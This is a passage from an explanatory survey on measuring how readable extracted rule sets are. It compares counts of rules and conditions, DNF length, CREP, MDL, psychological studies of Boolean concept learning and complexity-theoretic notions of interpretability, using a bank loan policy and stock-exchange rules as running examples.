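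An M-of-N rule needs far fewer tests as a decision diagram than as a tree. By calculation, the diagram needs M × (N − M + 1) tests, which is 24 for 4-of-9, compared with 209 in the smallest tree. Weighted sums over yes/no features can need much larger diagrams. In *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2021), de Colnet constructs weighted sums of n² yes/no features whose size grows exponentially with n even in DNNF. DNNF is a broad class of logical circuits in which parts joined by "and" never share a feature, and it includes DNF and ordered decision diagrams as special cases. The weights also affect the size, since *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014) proves that sums whose weights are all powers of two have diagrams of polynomial size.

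Succinctness is a coarse guide to readability. A translation that turns 10 conditions into 100 can pass the polynomial test, though a reader would notice the difference. Darwiche and Marquis also separate formats that people can read and write with some ease from formats that suit computation. They don't try to define the readable ones formally, and they consider the most powerful computational formats unsuitable for people to interpret directly. A format can therefore be excellent for checking by computer whether two rules are equivalent but still be a poor basis for a readability score.

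### DNF length as a working measure

Some researchers still score rules by converting them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure the complexity of an M-of-N rule by the number of conditions in its shortest DNF, which is M × C(N,M). They describe this as analogous to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of something. The analogy is loose, since the shortest description of a 4-of-9 rule is surely closer to "at least 4 of these 9" than to a list of 126 conjunctions.

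Their score is the logarithm of the DNF length divided by the logarithm of the maximum length possible with the available inputs, so it runs from 0 to 1. They use it to extract rules from single neurons of a network. Their algorithm sorts a neuron's inputs by connection strength, then tries every M for the strongest input, the two strongest, and so on. It keeps the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity, where β is the weight given to complexity.

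For one neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the algorithm returned a 5-of-13 rule. It returned a 3-of-4 rule under a mild penalty and a single condition under a heavy one. The single condition made about five times as many errors as the 5-of-13 rule. The DNF lengths of the three rules are 6,435, 12 and 1. Since the neuron receives 25 inputs, the rules' scores are about 0.49, 0.14 and 0.

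Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of these rules, but it affects which one the algorithm chooses. If β is 0.1, the algorithm will choose the 3-of-4 rule over the 5-of-13 rule even if its error rate is up to 3.5 percentage points higher. Dividing the raw lengths by the maximum instead would give the 5-of-13 rule a score of only about 0.0001, so a penalty of the same strength would have almost no effect. The choice between these scales isn't determined by anything about readers.

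The division also makes the score depend on inputs that the rule doesn't mention. A 3-of-4 rule scores 0.14 for a neuron with 25 inputs but about 0.03 for one with 128, even though the text is equally long in both cases. The scores are therefore comparable among rules for the same neuron, but much less so across layers or networks.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also used the measure across notations, comparing their M-of-N rules with those from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for optimal ordered rule lists. On the first layer of a small network trained on data about cars, CORELS reached an accuracy of 93.4% at a complexity of 0.124, and the M-of-N rules reached 90.3% at 0.131. They concluded that their rules were only marginally less accurate at a similar level of complexity. But DNF length is calculated from an M-of-N rule's full expansion, which readers don't need to read. Counting the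 conditions as written would have given the M-of-N rules a lower complexity at the same accuracy.

The measure can still be useful for tuning. On the final layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, setting β to 0.1 instead of 0 reduced the average complexity from 0.7 to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. The new rules are almost certainly easier to read. For a neuron with 128 inputs, though, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a DNF with roughly 10²⁷ conditions, so the score measures the length of a formula too long to write out.

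### A score for the logic or a score for the text

Different measures can give conflicting scores even for rules in the same canonical form. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) also starts from prime implicants, but it measures how long an explanation of a single decision has to be. Its measure, known in theoretical computer science as certificate complexity, is the smallest k for which every decision, yes or no, has an explanation with at most k conditions.

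For an M-of-N rule, M satisfied conditions explain a yes and N − M + 1 failed conditions explain a no, so k is the larger of these two numbers. It is 5 for 5-of-9, 6 for 4-of-9 and 8 for 8-of-10. DNF length ranks the three rules in the opposite order, at 630, 504 and 360. Someone who has to audit a printed list of rules might care about the length of the whole DNF, whereas an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her cares about the length of one explanation. Cooper and colleagues also make an assumption about what readers need when they define interpretability by short explanations.

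Both of these scores depend only on a rule's logic, so cosmetic rewriting can't change them. But this also means the bank can't use them to decide whether its clerks should get the 2-of-3 line, the three-part DNF or the misleading points system. All three have the same canonical form, so they get the same score. Redundant conditions don't affect the score either, because they disappear in the conversion to canonical form.

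A score computed from the text can tell the three versions apart, but someone has to choose how much each part of a notation adds to the score. Counting conditions gives 3 for the 2-of-3 line and 6 for the DNF, with nothing added for "at least 2 of". Rosenberg and colleagues count operators as well as conditions, which gives 4 for the 2-of-3 line and 10 for the DNF, but they add one unit for "at least 2 of", the same as for "and". Someone who thinks counting is much harder than checking a conjunction could add 8 units instead. The 2-of-3 line would then score 11, higher than the DNF. Scoring each rule by its shortest available version would still require someone to decide which notations are available and how to measure length in each.

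Where an exact canonical form is available, converting rules to it removes the differences between texts that a readability score is supposed to measure. Otherwise, the result depends on how much error the person converting the rules will accept. This argument is stronger than the claim that no canonical notation exists, but it only rules out conversion as a substitute for studying readers. A score based on the text could still be fair if the weights for different notations came from measurements of how quickly and accurately people apply them.

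## What do the usual counts measure, and do they agree?

Most papers that report on readability count rules, conditions or features, giving every part of a rule the same weight. They use the total as a proxy for readability instead of measuring it directly. Each common proxy stands for a different kind of effort.

| Proxy | Effort it stands for |
|---|---|
| Rules, or leaves of a tree | Getting through the whole rule set |
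| Conditions per rule | Applying one rule |
| Total conditions | Checking everything in the rule set |
| Feature occurrences | Looking up values, once per mention |
| Distinct features | Collecting the facts about a case |
| Constants | Keeping track of thresholds and other fixed values |
| Depth of a tree | Deciding the case that needs the most tests |

A single proxy for readability, such as the number of conditions, can give different totals for the same logic. The bank's loan policy has 5 conditions as an ordered list, 12 as an unordered set and 3 as a 2-of-3 rule. As a tree, it has 5 if each branching point counts once, but 16 if the conditions along every path are added up. Only the number of distinct features stays the same in every version, at 3.

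Different measures of readability can disagree even within one notation. A decision tree with 15 yes-or-no tests always has 16 leaves, but its depth can be anything from 4 to 15.

### One colour rule, three sets of counts

Sabbatini and Calegari use a rule about colour to show the problem. An extractor could write "output A if colour is blue" and "output A if colour is red" as two rules. It could also write one rule with "or" between the two comparisons, or one rule that tests whether the colour is in the set {blue, red}.

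| Version | Rules | Feature occurrences | Comparisons | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One rule with "or" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One rule with a set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These counts rate one rule as better than two, but the last two versions differ only in wording, like the two forms of the nurse-or-teacher condition. The paper concludes that the counts perfectly indicate conciseness but are unsuitable as measures of readability.

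Only the number of constants stays the same, and here it matches the two comparisons the reader has to make. But it can differ between equivalent rules. If green is the only other possible colour, "colour is not green" is equivalent to all three versions and has one constant.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, present an algorithm that turns a neural network into a rule list with exactly the same predictions. To make the list easier to understand, they want few rules that each use few features. Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The extracted list has three rules: red and big tomatoes are ripe, red and medium ones are ripe, and all others are unripe. Replacing the first two with "red and not small" leaves two rules instead of three and two conditions instead of four.

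The algorithm can also add conditions to some rules just to make rules from different neurons faster to combine. It puts the features in a fixed order, and a rule can mention the third feature only if it also mentions the first two.

### Counting the stock-exchange rules

The rules that CART and CReEPy extracted from the stock-exchange model are a harder test because they differ in notation as well as wording. CART's six rules use only two of the seven indices, EU (European) and EM (emerging markets). Sabbatini and Calegari print these rules first as CART returned them, then in a simplified form that makes the same predictions.

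| Rule | Conditions as printed | Conditions after simplification | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU ≤ −0.00, EU ≤ −0.02 | EU ≤ −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2 | EU ≤ −0.00, EU > −0.02 | EU ≤ −0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | EU > −0.00, EU ≤ 0.01, EM ≤ 0.00 | EU ≤ 0.01, EM ≤ 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | EU > −0.00, EU ≤ 0.01, EM > 0.00 | EU ≤ 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 5 | EU > −0.00, EU > 0.01, EM ≤ 0.01 | EM ≤ 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | EU > −0.00, EU > 0.01, EM > 0.01 | none | 0.02 |

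The printed rules work in any order, but the simplified ones form an ordered list.

CReEPy's two rules are also an ordered list:

1. If FTSE is between −0.05 and 0.04 and EU is between −0.04 and 0.04, predict −0.02 × BOVESPA − 0.05 × DAX − 0.05 × EM + 0.63 × NIKKEI + 0.47 × SP.
2. Otherwise, predict 0.01.

The next table counts each interval as one condition. Feature occurrences include those in the formula, and constants include outputs and weights.

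| Count | CART as printed | CART simplified | CReEPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total conditions | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Conditions per rule | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature occurrences | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Distinct features | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Constants | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| R² against the black box | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Either extractor can look better, depending on which of the usual counts is used. CReEPy has fewer rules, conditions and constants than simplified CART, but more feature occurrences and far more distinct features. The two tie on conditions per rule.

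Small decisions about counting can change the result. If each of CReEPy's intervals counts as two inequalities, its average rises to two conditions per rule, and it no longer ties with simplified CART, which then has the lower average. The listing also names all seven indices at the start of every rule. If a program counted those mentions too, the totals would be 48 feature occurrences for simplified CART and 21 for CReEPy, which reverses their order.

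Rounding also affects the counts. Rules 2, 3 and 4 all have a printed output of 0.00, so a reader could replace them with "if EU ≤ 0.01, predict 0.00". The list would then have four rules and three conditions, and its predictions would be the same to two decimal places. But the unrounded outputs may differ, and a difference in the third decimal place can matter for daily market movements, so the shorter list might have a lower R².

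Neither CART version would satisfy Sabbatini and Calegari, who want to penalise both redundant and implicit conditions. Removing only the redundant ones, such as "EU > −0.00" next to "EU > 0.01", leaves 13 conditions. This version scores much worse on total conditions than the simplified list, which has 6, because the total leaves out implicit conditions.

### Nodes against symbols in Trepan's trees

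Researchers found the same disagreement in the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced Trepan, which queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from its answers. The tree's branching points, called internal nodes, can contain M-of-N tests. Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility hard to measure, so they instead measured a tree's complexity in two ways, by counting its internal nodes and by counting its symbols. An ordinary test counts as one symbol, and an M-of-N test counts as N.

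The table compares Trepan with two algorithms that learn trees directly from data: C4.5, which uses ordinary tests, and ID2-of-3, which uses M-of-N tests. It lists the average number of nodes, then the average number of symbols.

| Data set | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 / 17.5 | 15.7 / 48.8 | 11.8 / 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 11.2 / 11.2 | 12.6 / 47.5 | 9.2 / 23.8 |
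| Protein-coding DNA | 155.0 / 155.0 | 66.0 / 455.3 | 10.0 / 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 20.1 / 20.1 | 19.2 / 77.3 | 11.2 / 20.8 |

Trepan's trees have fewer nodes than C4.5's on all four data sets, but more symbols on three of them. The exception is protein-coding DNA, where C4.5's tree is so large that it has more of both. Trepan and ID2-of-3 both use M-of-N tests, and for every data set the two counts agree on which of their trees is smaller. Four data sets are few, but this is the pattern one would expect if the disagreement comes from the notation.

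Craven and Shavlik concluded that Trepan's trees are as comprehensible as those of conventional algorithms. The node count supports a stronger claim, but the symbol count on the promoter data supports a weaker one. They had capped Trepan's trees at 15 internal nodes, which directly limits the node count, but a single node can still hold a long M-of-N test with many symbols.

Neither the node count nor the symbol count depends on M, the minimum number of conditions that must hold in an M-of-N test. A 1-of-9 test, a 4-of-9 test and a 9-of-9 test each count as one node and nine symbols, although the first is a plain "or" and the last a plain "and". DNF length does depend on M, but it measures the test's full expansion into disjunctive normal form instead of the rule that people read.

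### Margot and Luta's simplicity score

Some researchers have built scores specifically to compare algorithms that return different shapes. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, begin with the total number of conditions in a model:

Int(model) = sum of the lengths of all its rules

An algorithm's simplicity score is the smallest total number of conditions among the algorithms compared, divided by the algorithm's own total. The simplest algorithm scores 1, and one with four times as many conditions scores 0.25. Margot and Luta then combine simplicity with accuracy and stability in a broader interpretability score.

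For the stock-exchange rules, with the totals of 16, 6 and 2 above, the formula gives 0.13 for CART as printed, 0.33 for simplified CART and 1 for CReEPy. The two versions of CART make identical predictions. CReEPy's own formula adds nothing to its total, because a rule's length includes only its conditions.

A rule is defined here as a conjunction of tests followed by a prediction. Trees fit this definition once they are converted into rules. The definition doesn't cover M-of-N rules or degrees of membership, and it doesn't account for the complexity of a formula output. An oblique condition would presumably count as a single test, however many features it adds up.

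The scores also depend on which algorithms are in the group. On Boston house-price data, the Covering Algorithm scored 1.0, SIRUS 0.52 and a regression tree 0.26. Without the Covering Algorithm, SIRUS would score about 1 and the tree about 0.5, though neither would have changed. Margot and Luta acknowledge that the score makes sense only within a group. They suggest that surveying people on the largest rule set they would accept could supply a fixed reference point.

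They also question whether 100 rules with one condition each should get the same total as one rule with 100 conditions. We can't tell from their experiments how much this matters, because they chose settings that kept rule lengths similar across algorithms. The totals therefore mostly reflect the number of rules.

The total also doesn't measure how rules combine. In a tree, one path determines the prediction. RuleFit and NodeHarvest instead add up weighted contributions from many rules, so a reader has to find every rule that applies and do the sum. Counting this extra work wouldn't have changed the ranking here, because these two algorithms already had the lowest simplicity scores on all six regression data sets.

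Order could matter more, because RIPPER and PART produce ordered lists and the formula doesn't count the earlier rules that a reader has to rule out before applying a later one. By Margot and Luta's own averages, RIPPER is the simplest of the three classification algorithms they tested only for data about speakers' accents, although they call it the simplest overall. CART is simplest for wine quality and forest cover, and counting the earlier rules would widen its lead on those two.

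### Counting the conditions behind each decision

*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure that does charge for order. Its name is CREP, short for Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability:

CREP = sum over all rules of (conditions in the rule × share of training cases it decides)

One measure is the average number of conditions used to decide a case. For a tree, these are the conditions on the path that decides the case. In an ordered list, each rule's count also includes the conditions of all the rules above it. In an unordered set with a final "else", the "else" rule's count includes the conditions of all the other rules. A long rule that rarely applies adds little to the average.

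On the study's data about a bank's marketing campaign, RuleCOSI+, which condenses a large collection of trees into an ordered list, returned three rules. The first two have three conditions each, and the third is a default. They classify 74.4%, 14.8% and 10.9% of the cases, so CREP is 3 × 0.744 + 6 × 0.148 + 6 × 0.109, or about 3.8. An ordinary decision tree also had three rules, but its CREP is about 1.9. Re-RX with J48graft, which prunes a neural network and then uses a decision tree to derive rules from it, returned five rules with a CREP of about 1.0.

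Three of those five rules predict the same class when the result of an earlier campaign is "unknown", "failure" or "other". The researchers merge them into "not success", which reduces the five rules to three. This cosmetic change improves the rule count but leaves CREP at about 1.0. But joining the same three conditions with "or" would produce a rule with three conditions and raise CREP to about 3.0. CREP therefore has the same weakness as the counts in the colour example, although different changes in notation affect it.

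Across ten data sets, the number of rules and CREP give very different rankings.

| Method | Average rules | Average CREP |
|---|---|---|
| RuleCOSI+ | 2.97 | 3.66 |
| Decision tree | 3.42 | 1.57 |
| Re-RX with J48graft | 6.90 | 1.67 |
| J48graft | 19.81 | 2.75 |
| FBTs | 24.52 | 2.52 |

RuleCOSI+ has the fewest rules but the worst CREP. Its average number of conditions per rule is also low, so its poor CREP comes mainly from the penalty for rule order. The researchers tuned every method for accuracy and a small number of rules, and tuning for CREP might have changed the ranking.

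The two measures can also disagree when both methods return trees. They rank J48graft and the ordinary decision tree the same way on seven of the ten data sets, but on the other three, J48graft has more leaves but a lower CREP. J48graft can give each category of a feature its own branch, which produces a wide tree with short paths.

Counting the extra conditions that order makes a reader check seems right in principle, but CREP probably overcounts them. If all eight combinations of the three loan conditions are equally common, the loan tree has a CREP of 2.5 and the ordered list a CREP of 4. However, the second rule in the list tests income and debt at the same thresholds as the first, so a clerk who has just checked them doesn't need to look again. CREP counts five conditions for reaching the third rule, although the clerk has only three facts to find out about the applicant.

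CREP doesn't solve the problem of notation either. All five methods in the study produce plain conditions, and the formula includes no penalty for "at least M of N", fuzzy labels or weighted sums. On the stock-exchange rules, CReEPy would score 2 however many cases its first rule decides, because the default inherits the same two conditions. The printed CART tree would score between 2 and 3. CReEPy would therefore do at least as well as the tree, and its five-term formula would again add nothing to its score.

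The researchers consider CREP appropriate because its high values for RuleCOSI+ match their own judgement of two example rule sets. They did not test CREP on readers. They also argue that numerical thresholds, such as a credit amount of 10,841.5, are harder to understand than categories, but CREP counts each as one condition.

### What extraction papers count now

Recent papers on rule extraction still rely on simple counts, and some use them for purposes other than measuring readability. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes an extractor that writes rules for deep neural networks as logic programs, counts how often each feature occurs in the rules and uses its share of all occurrences to measure its importance. Cosmetic rewriting affects this measure too. By this measure, EU has an importance of 75% in the printed CART rules and 67% in the simplified ones, although the predictions are identical.

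*NeuroRule* (2026) presents a method that evolves rule sets to imitate neural networks, and describes the rule sets as more concise than the networks. A network can have thousands of parameters, so this is easy to achieve, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two extractors. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) compares types of rules by how hard it is for a computer to verify that a rule holds for the network, which may not match how hard the rule is for a person to read.

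In *From MLPs to Logic*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie use more direct proxies: the number of rules, the average and maximum number of conditions per rule, and a score that combines these figures. Their pipeline uses CART to extract plain rules from a neural network, so all the rules they count are in the same notation. On breast-cancer data, CART produced 14 rules, which were 89% accurate in their system. Removing three raised the accuracy to 92%, and further selection produced a set of four rules with the same accuracy.

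Going from 14 rules to four within one notation very likely makes the set quicker to read. But the 14 rules are the paths of a tree, so removing one leaves its cases without a rule unless a default covers them. Similarly, GridREx's single rule for the stock-exchange data gives no prediction for part of the range of possible inputs, so counting rules makes the set look simpler without showing that it is incomplete.

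## Could mathematics supply a measure that does not depend on notation?

Counts of rules or conditions change when someone rewrites a rule, because they measure one version of the text. A mathematical measure could avoid this by scoring something that all versions of the rule share. Two candidates are the length of the shortest possible description of the rules and the amount of computation it takes to answer questions about them.

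### Rules and errors in the same unit

The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a method for choosing between explanations of data. It prefers the explanation with the smallest total of:

bits to describe the rules + bits to describe the data, given the rules

For extracted rules, the data are the black box's outputs, so the second part only has to identify the cases the rules get wrong. This is attractive because length and fidelity then have the same unit, so nobody has to choose a penalty like Odense and d'Avila Garcez's β.

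Suppose the bank has 1,000 past applications, and its current rules disagree with the black box on 60 of them. There are C(1000,60) possible groups of 60, so identifying the right one takes log₂ C(1000,60), or about 323 bits. With 50 disagreements it would take about 282. A new rule that corrects ten disagreements therefore saves about 41 bits, and is worth adding if it takes fewer than 41 bits to write down.

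Suppose the new rule is a 4-of-9 rule on a form with 16 yes/no features. Naming one feature takes 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. If the language has an operator for "at least M of these", the nine features take 36 bits and M takes another 4, for a total of 40. The rule's DNF has 504 conditions, so naming the feature in each one takes 2,016 bits in total.

The DNF isn't the shortest plain version, because nested formulas can share conditions. The 2-of-3 loan rule, for example, has six conditions in DNF but only five as "income and (debt or job), or debt and job". The 4-of-9 rule can be shortened by splitting the nine conditions into a group of four and a group of five, then listing each way the groups can supply four between them. Splitting the groups again gives a formula with 68 conditions, or 272 bits, and there may be shorter ones.

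| Version of the 4-of-9 rule | Bits for naming features and M | Errors it must correct, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| With a threshold operator | 40 | 10 |
| Nested formula | 272 | 54 |
| DNF | 2,016 | Never worth adding |

These calculations leave out the bits for brackets, "and" and "or"; counting them would widen the gaps. All three versions make the same predictions, but whether MDL selects the rule depends on the language it is written in. *Measuring logic complexity can guide pattern discovery* (2016) similarly reports that threshold functions have exceptionally high complexity under its own logical measure.

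### The invariance theorem and its constant

A well-known result, the invariance theorem, seems to remove this dependence. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity in universal languages, meaning those that can express any computation. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Here K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in U that produces x. The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and neither interpreter depends on x.

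The constant is negligible for an object of a billion bits, but not for a page of rules. If one rule set is longer than another in U, the theorem guarantees the same order in V only when the difference is more than 2c, because the first could be c bits shorter in V and the second c bits longer. A list of ten rules with three conditions each takes 360 bits if naming a feature takes 4 bits and naming a threshold takes 8. Two rule sets of at most this length can't differ by more than 360 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their order once c reaches 180 bits. This is about 22 characters of ordinary computer text, and few practical interpreters are that short.

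A smaller example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose one extractor returns a single 4-of-9 rule and another returns plain rules with 20 conditions, which take 80 bits. In a language with a threshold operator, the 4-of-9 rule takes 40 bits and is shorter. In a language without one, defining the operator might add 100 bits, making the rule longer at 140. If each extractor returned ten times as much, the threshold rules would be shorter in both languages, because one definition would serve all ten. The theorem is about this kind of saving over long texts, but extractors try to keep their texts short.

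The theorem also does not apply to DNF, which can express any rule over yes/no features but cannot define an operator once and reuse it. The difference in length between a rule's DNF and M-of-N versions therefore has no upper limit. In practice, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so anyone who wants actual numbers has to choose a more limited language and accept its bias toward some rules.

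### Does human learning favour one logical language?

Psychology could settle the choice if people represented rules in one particular language. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people learn categories from examples.

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories that contain four of the eight possible objects defined by three yes/no features. These categories fall into six types if those that differ only by swapping features or their values are counted as the same. Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard. Type VI was the hardest.

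Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that this difficulty follows Boolean complexity, the number of conditions in the shortest equivalent formula built from "and", "or" and "not". He tested the idea on 41 types of category with three or four features, using pictures of "amoebas" that differed in features such as the size and shading of their nuclei. Participants saw all the examples and non-examples of a new species on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw each amoeba again on its own and said whether it belonged to the species.

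In experiments with 215 participants, accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples", although swapping the labels does not change Boolean complexity. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Feldman concluded that difficulty is directly proportional to Boolean complexity, but acknowledged that much of the variation remained unexplained.

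Some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible, because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable and he had used approximate methods. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) gives shorter formulas for some of Shepard's types, and the corrected lengths no longer predicted the order of difficulty. The table compares Feldman's lengths with the corrected ones listed in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013). The last column shows Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's own rival measure.

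| Type | A rule of this type | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both true or both false | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | b if c holds, otherwise a | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | at least 2 of a, b and c | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| V | a holds exactly when both b and c hold | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | an odd number of a, b and c hold | 10 | 10 | 4 |

After the correction, type III is as short as type II, though people find type III harder. Types III, IV and V are equally hard but have three different lengths.

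Type IV is the bank's loan policy. If "at least 2 of" were an operator, type IV would need only three conditions. Type II needs four, yet people learn it more easily. This suggests that a measure should treat a threshold operator as adding some complexity, but not how much. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird raise a similar objection about "or else", which means that one alternative holds but not both. They see no good reason to exclude it, but including it makes the predictions much worse, because type VI, the hardest type, can then be written as "a or else b or else c". That has three conditions instead of ten, which makes type VI shorter than type III.

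Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose that people picture the possible cases and drop irrelevant features. If a disease occurs with fever and a rash, whether or not the patient has a headache, two cases merge into "fever, rash". The number of remaining cases, or mental models, predicts the difficulty. It explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, compared with about 50% for Feldman's more elaborate 2006 measure, but it doesn't separate type II from type III either. They note that mental models resemble DNF, so a score based on them would probably favour plain rules over long M-of-N rules.

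In an experiment with three switches that controlled a light, people also described the categories in words. Only 2% of the descriptions were the shortest formula in "and", "or" and "not". Most listed alternatives, but many went beyond these operators. One person added up the switches turned to the right, and another wrote that the light comes on when the switches are "all on or all off". People seem to adopt a new operator when it makes a category easy to describe, which makes it hard to fix one list of operators in advance. The order of difficulty also appears to differ between switches and pictures, so difficulty doesn't depend on the logic alone.

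### A direct comparison of operators

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used differences in learning to test which operators people rely on. They point out that the rule "red or else square" is long in a language that has only "and", "or" and "not", but short if "or else" is a basic operator. A learner who prefers short rules will therefore make different mistakes depending on the language.

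The researchers recruited 1,596 people online and taught them 108 categories. Each participant had to work out the meaning of an invented word, "wudsy", from 25 small sets of coloured shapes. For each set, they guessed which shapes were wudsy and then saw the right answers. The researchers then built a model of a learner that prefers short rules, fitted it once for each logical language, and tested it on sequences of sets left out of the fitting.

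The results below cover categories that need only propositional logic. The score is a log-likelihood, and values closer to zero mean better predictions. The last column gives the share of variation in people's responses that the model explained.

| Language | Score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% |
| "And", "or", "not", "if and only if" | −16,305 | 88% |
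| CNF | −16,332 | 89% |
| DNF | −16,344 | 89% |
| "And", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 87% |
| "Not both" only | −16,816 | 84% |
| "Neither … nor" only | −16,860 | 85% |

The model clearly did better with a preference for short rules. Without one, it explained 77% in its best language. The experiment is also evidence against the two languages with a single operator, though either can express every rule. But it could not distinguish among the top four languages. This is a serious limitation for a readability score, because the same rule can have very different lengths in CNF and DNF, as the earlier rule about ten document requirements showed.

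None of the languages had an operator for "at least M of these features", which a comparison with M-of-N rules would need most. In a second analysis, which covered all 108 categories, some languages had operators for counting objects, as in "exactly two objects are blue". The second-best language had these operators, but the best one didn't. Piantadosi and colleagues add that few of their categories involved small numbers, so this result is weak evidence about whether counting comes naturally.

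Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, also found that an MDL theory gave a good account of how people learned a wide range of categories with two dimensions. This is good evidence that categories with short descriptions tend to be easier to learn, but learning a category differs from reading a rule. The participants had to work out the rule from examples, and in Feldman's experiments they also had to remember it, whereas the bank's clerks have the rule on paper and have to apply it. An awkwardly written rule is harder for them to use even if a shorter equivalent exists. Boolean complexity doesn't measure that difficulty, because it gives every version of a rule the same score, just as canonical forms do.

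### The cost of answering questions

The second mathematical approach compares classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer the questions people ask about them. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) define one class of models as strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if answering it for the first is a problem in some complexity class, while answering it for the second is hard for a strictly larger complexity class.

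The most important distinction is between "easy" problems, which a computer can solve in polynomial time (for example, n² steps for a model of size n), and "hard" problems, which have no polynomial-time method unless some widely believed mathematical assumptions are false.

Barceló and colleagues study four questions. Suppose the bank has approved an applicant with enough income and more than 2 years in the job, but too much debt.

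- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? Losing either of the two satisfied conditions is enough, so the answer is one.
- Do certain facts guarantee the decision? Income and job together do.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? Here it has two members.
- If only some facts are known, how many of the possible cases get a yes? With a sufficient income, three of the four combinations of debt and job lead to approval.

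For a tree, the last question is easy because every case follows one path. If there are n features and a path tests k of them, 2^(n−k) cases end at its leaf, and adding up these numbers for the yes leaves gives the answer. For a weighted sum, the third question is easy instead. One takes the facts that contribute most to the decision, in order, until the remaining features can't reverse it. Under the points system with 2, 3 and 4 points and a threshold of 5, if an applicant meets all three conditions, the ones worth 4 and 3 points are enough to settle the decision.

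Counting the cases that get a yes is hard for weighted sums in general, because many different combinations of weights can reach the threshold. It is easier for an M-of-N rule, because all its conditions have equal weight. For a 4-of-9 rule, adding the binomial coefficients from C(9,4) to C(9,9) shows that 382 of the 512 cases get a yes.

All four questions are hard for DNF because each includes, as a special case, the question of whether a formula outputs yes for every case. Each alternative in a DNF is easy to check by itself, but the alternatives may cover all cases only in combination, and there is no known fast way to check whether they do. The questions are also hard for ordered lists, since any DNF can be turned into an ordered list by writing each alternative as a yes rule and adding a default of no.

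| Question | Free decision diagrams | DNF and ordered lists | Weighted sums | M-of-N rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | easy | hard | easy | easy |
| Do these facts suffice? | easy | hard | easy | easy |
| Smallest sufficient set | hard | hard | easy | easy |
| Number of yes cases | easy | hard | hard | easy |

The columns for diagrams and weighted sums come from Barceló and colleagues, and the other two follow from the arguments above. Free decision diagrams, which include decision trees, test no feature twice on any path. Counting is easier for diagrams, but finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for weighted sums, so even this approach doesn't give a single order of notations. It does support the common belief that both are easier to interpret than neural networks, although counting is equally hard for weighted sums and networks.

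Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use nine questions and count how many are easy to answer for each class of classifier. Some questions concern single decisions. Others concern the whole model, such as which features never matter, or whether an increase in income could ever turn an approval into a refusal.

All nine questions are easy for decision trees. This doesn't contradict the "hard" entry for diagrams, because the nine don't include the smallest sufficient set as Barceló and colleagues define it. None of the nine is easy for DNF, ordered lists, random forests or neural networks. By this count, the bank's four-line list falls in the same group as neural networks, which is a strange result for a measure of readability.

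Researchers have since extended the approach. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) distinguishes explaining single decisions from understanding a model's overall logic, and analyses both for trees, linear models and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies complexity theory to combinations of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies it to models that add up a separate contribution from each feature.

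### Why this ranks classes and not rule sets

Computational complexity describes how the work of answering questions about a model grows as the model gets larger. It can't compare two particular rule sets, because each has a fixed size. A tree with six leaves gets the same rating as a tree with 6,000, because both belong to the same class. The four-line list for the loan policy belongs to a hard class, even though anyone can answer all the questions about the policy by checking eight combinations of inputs.

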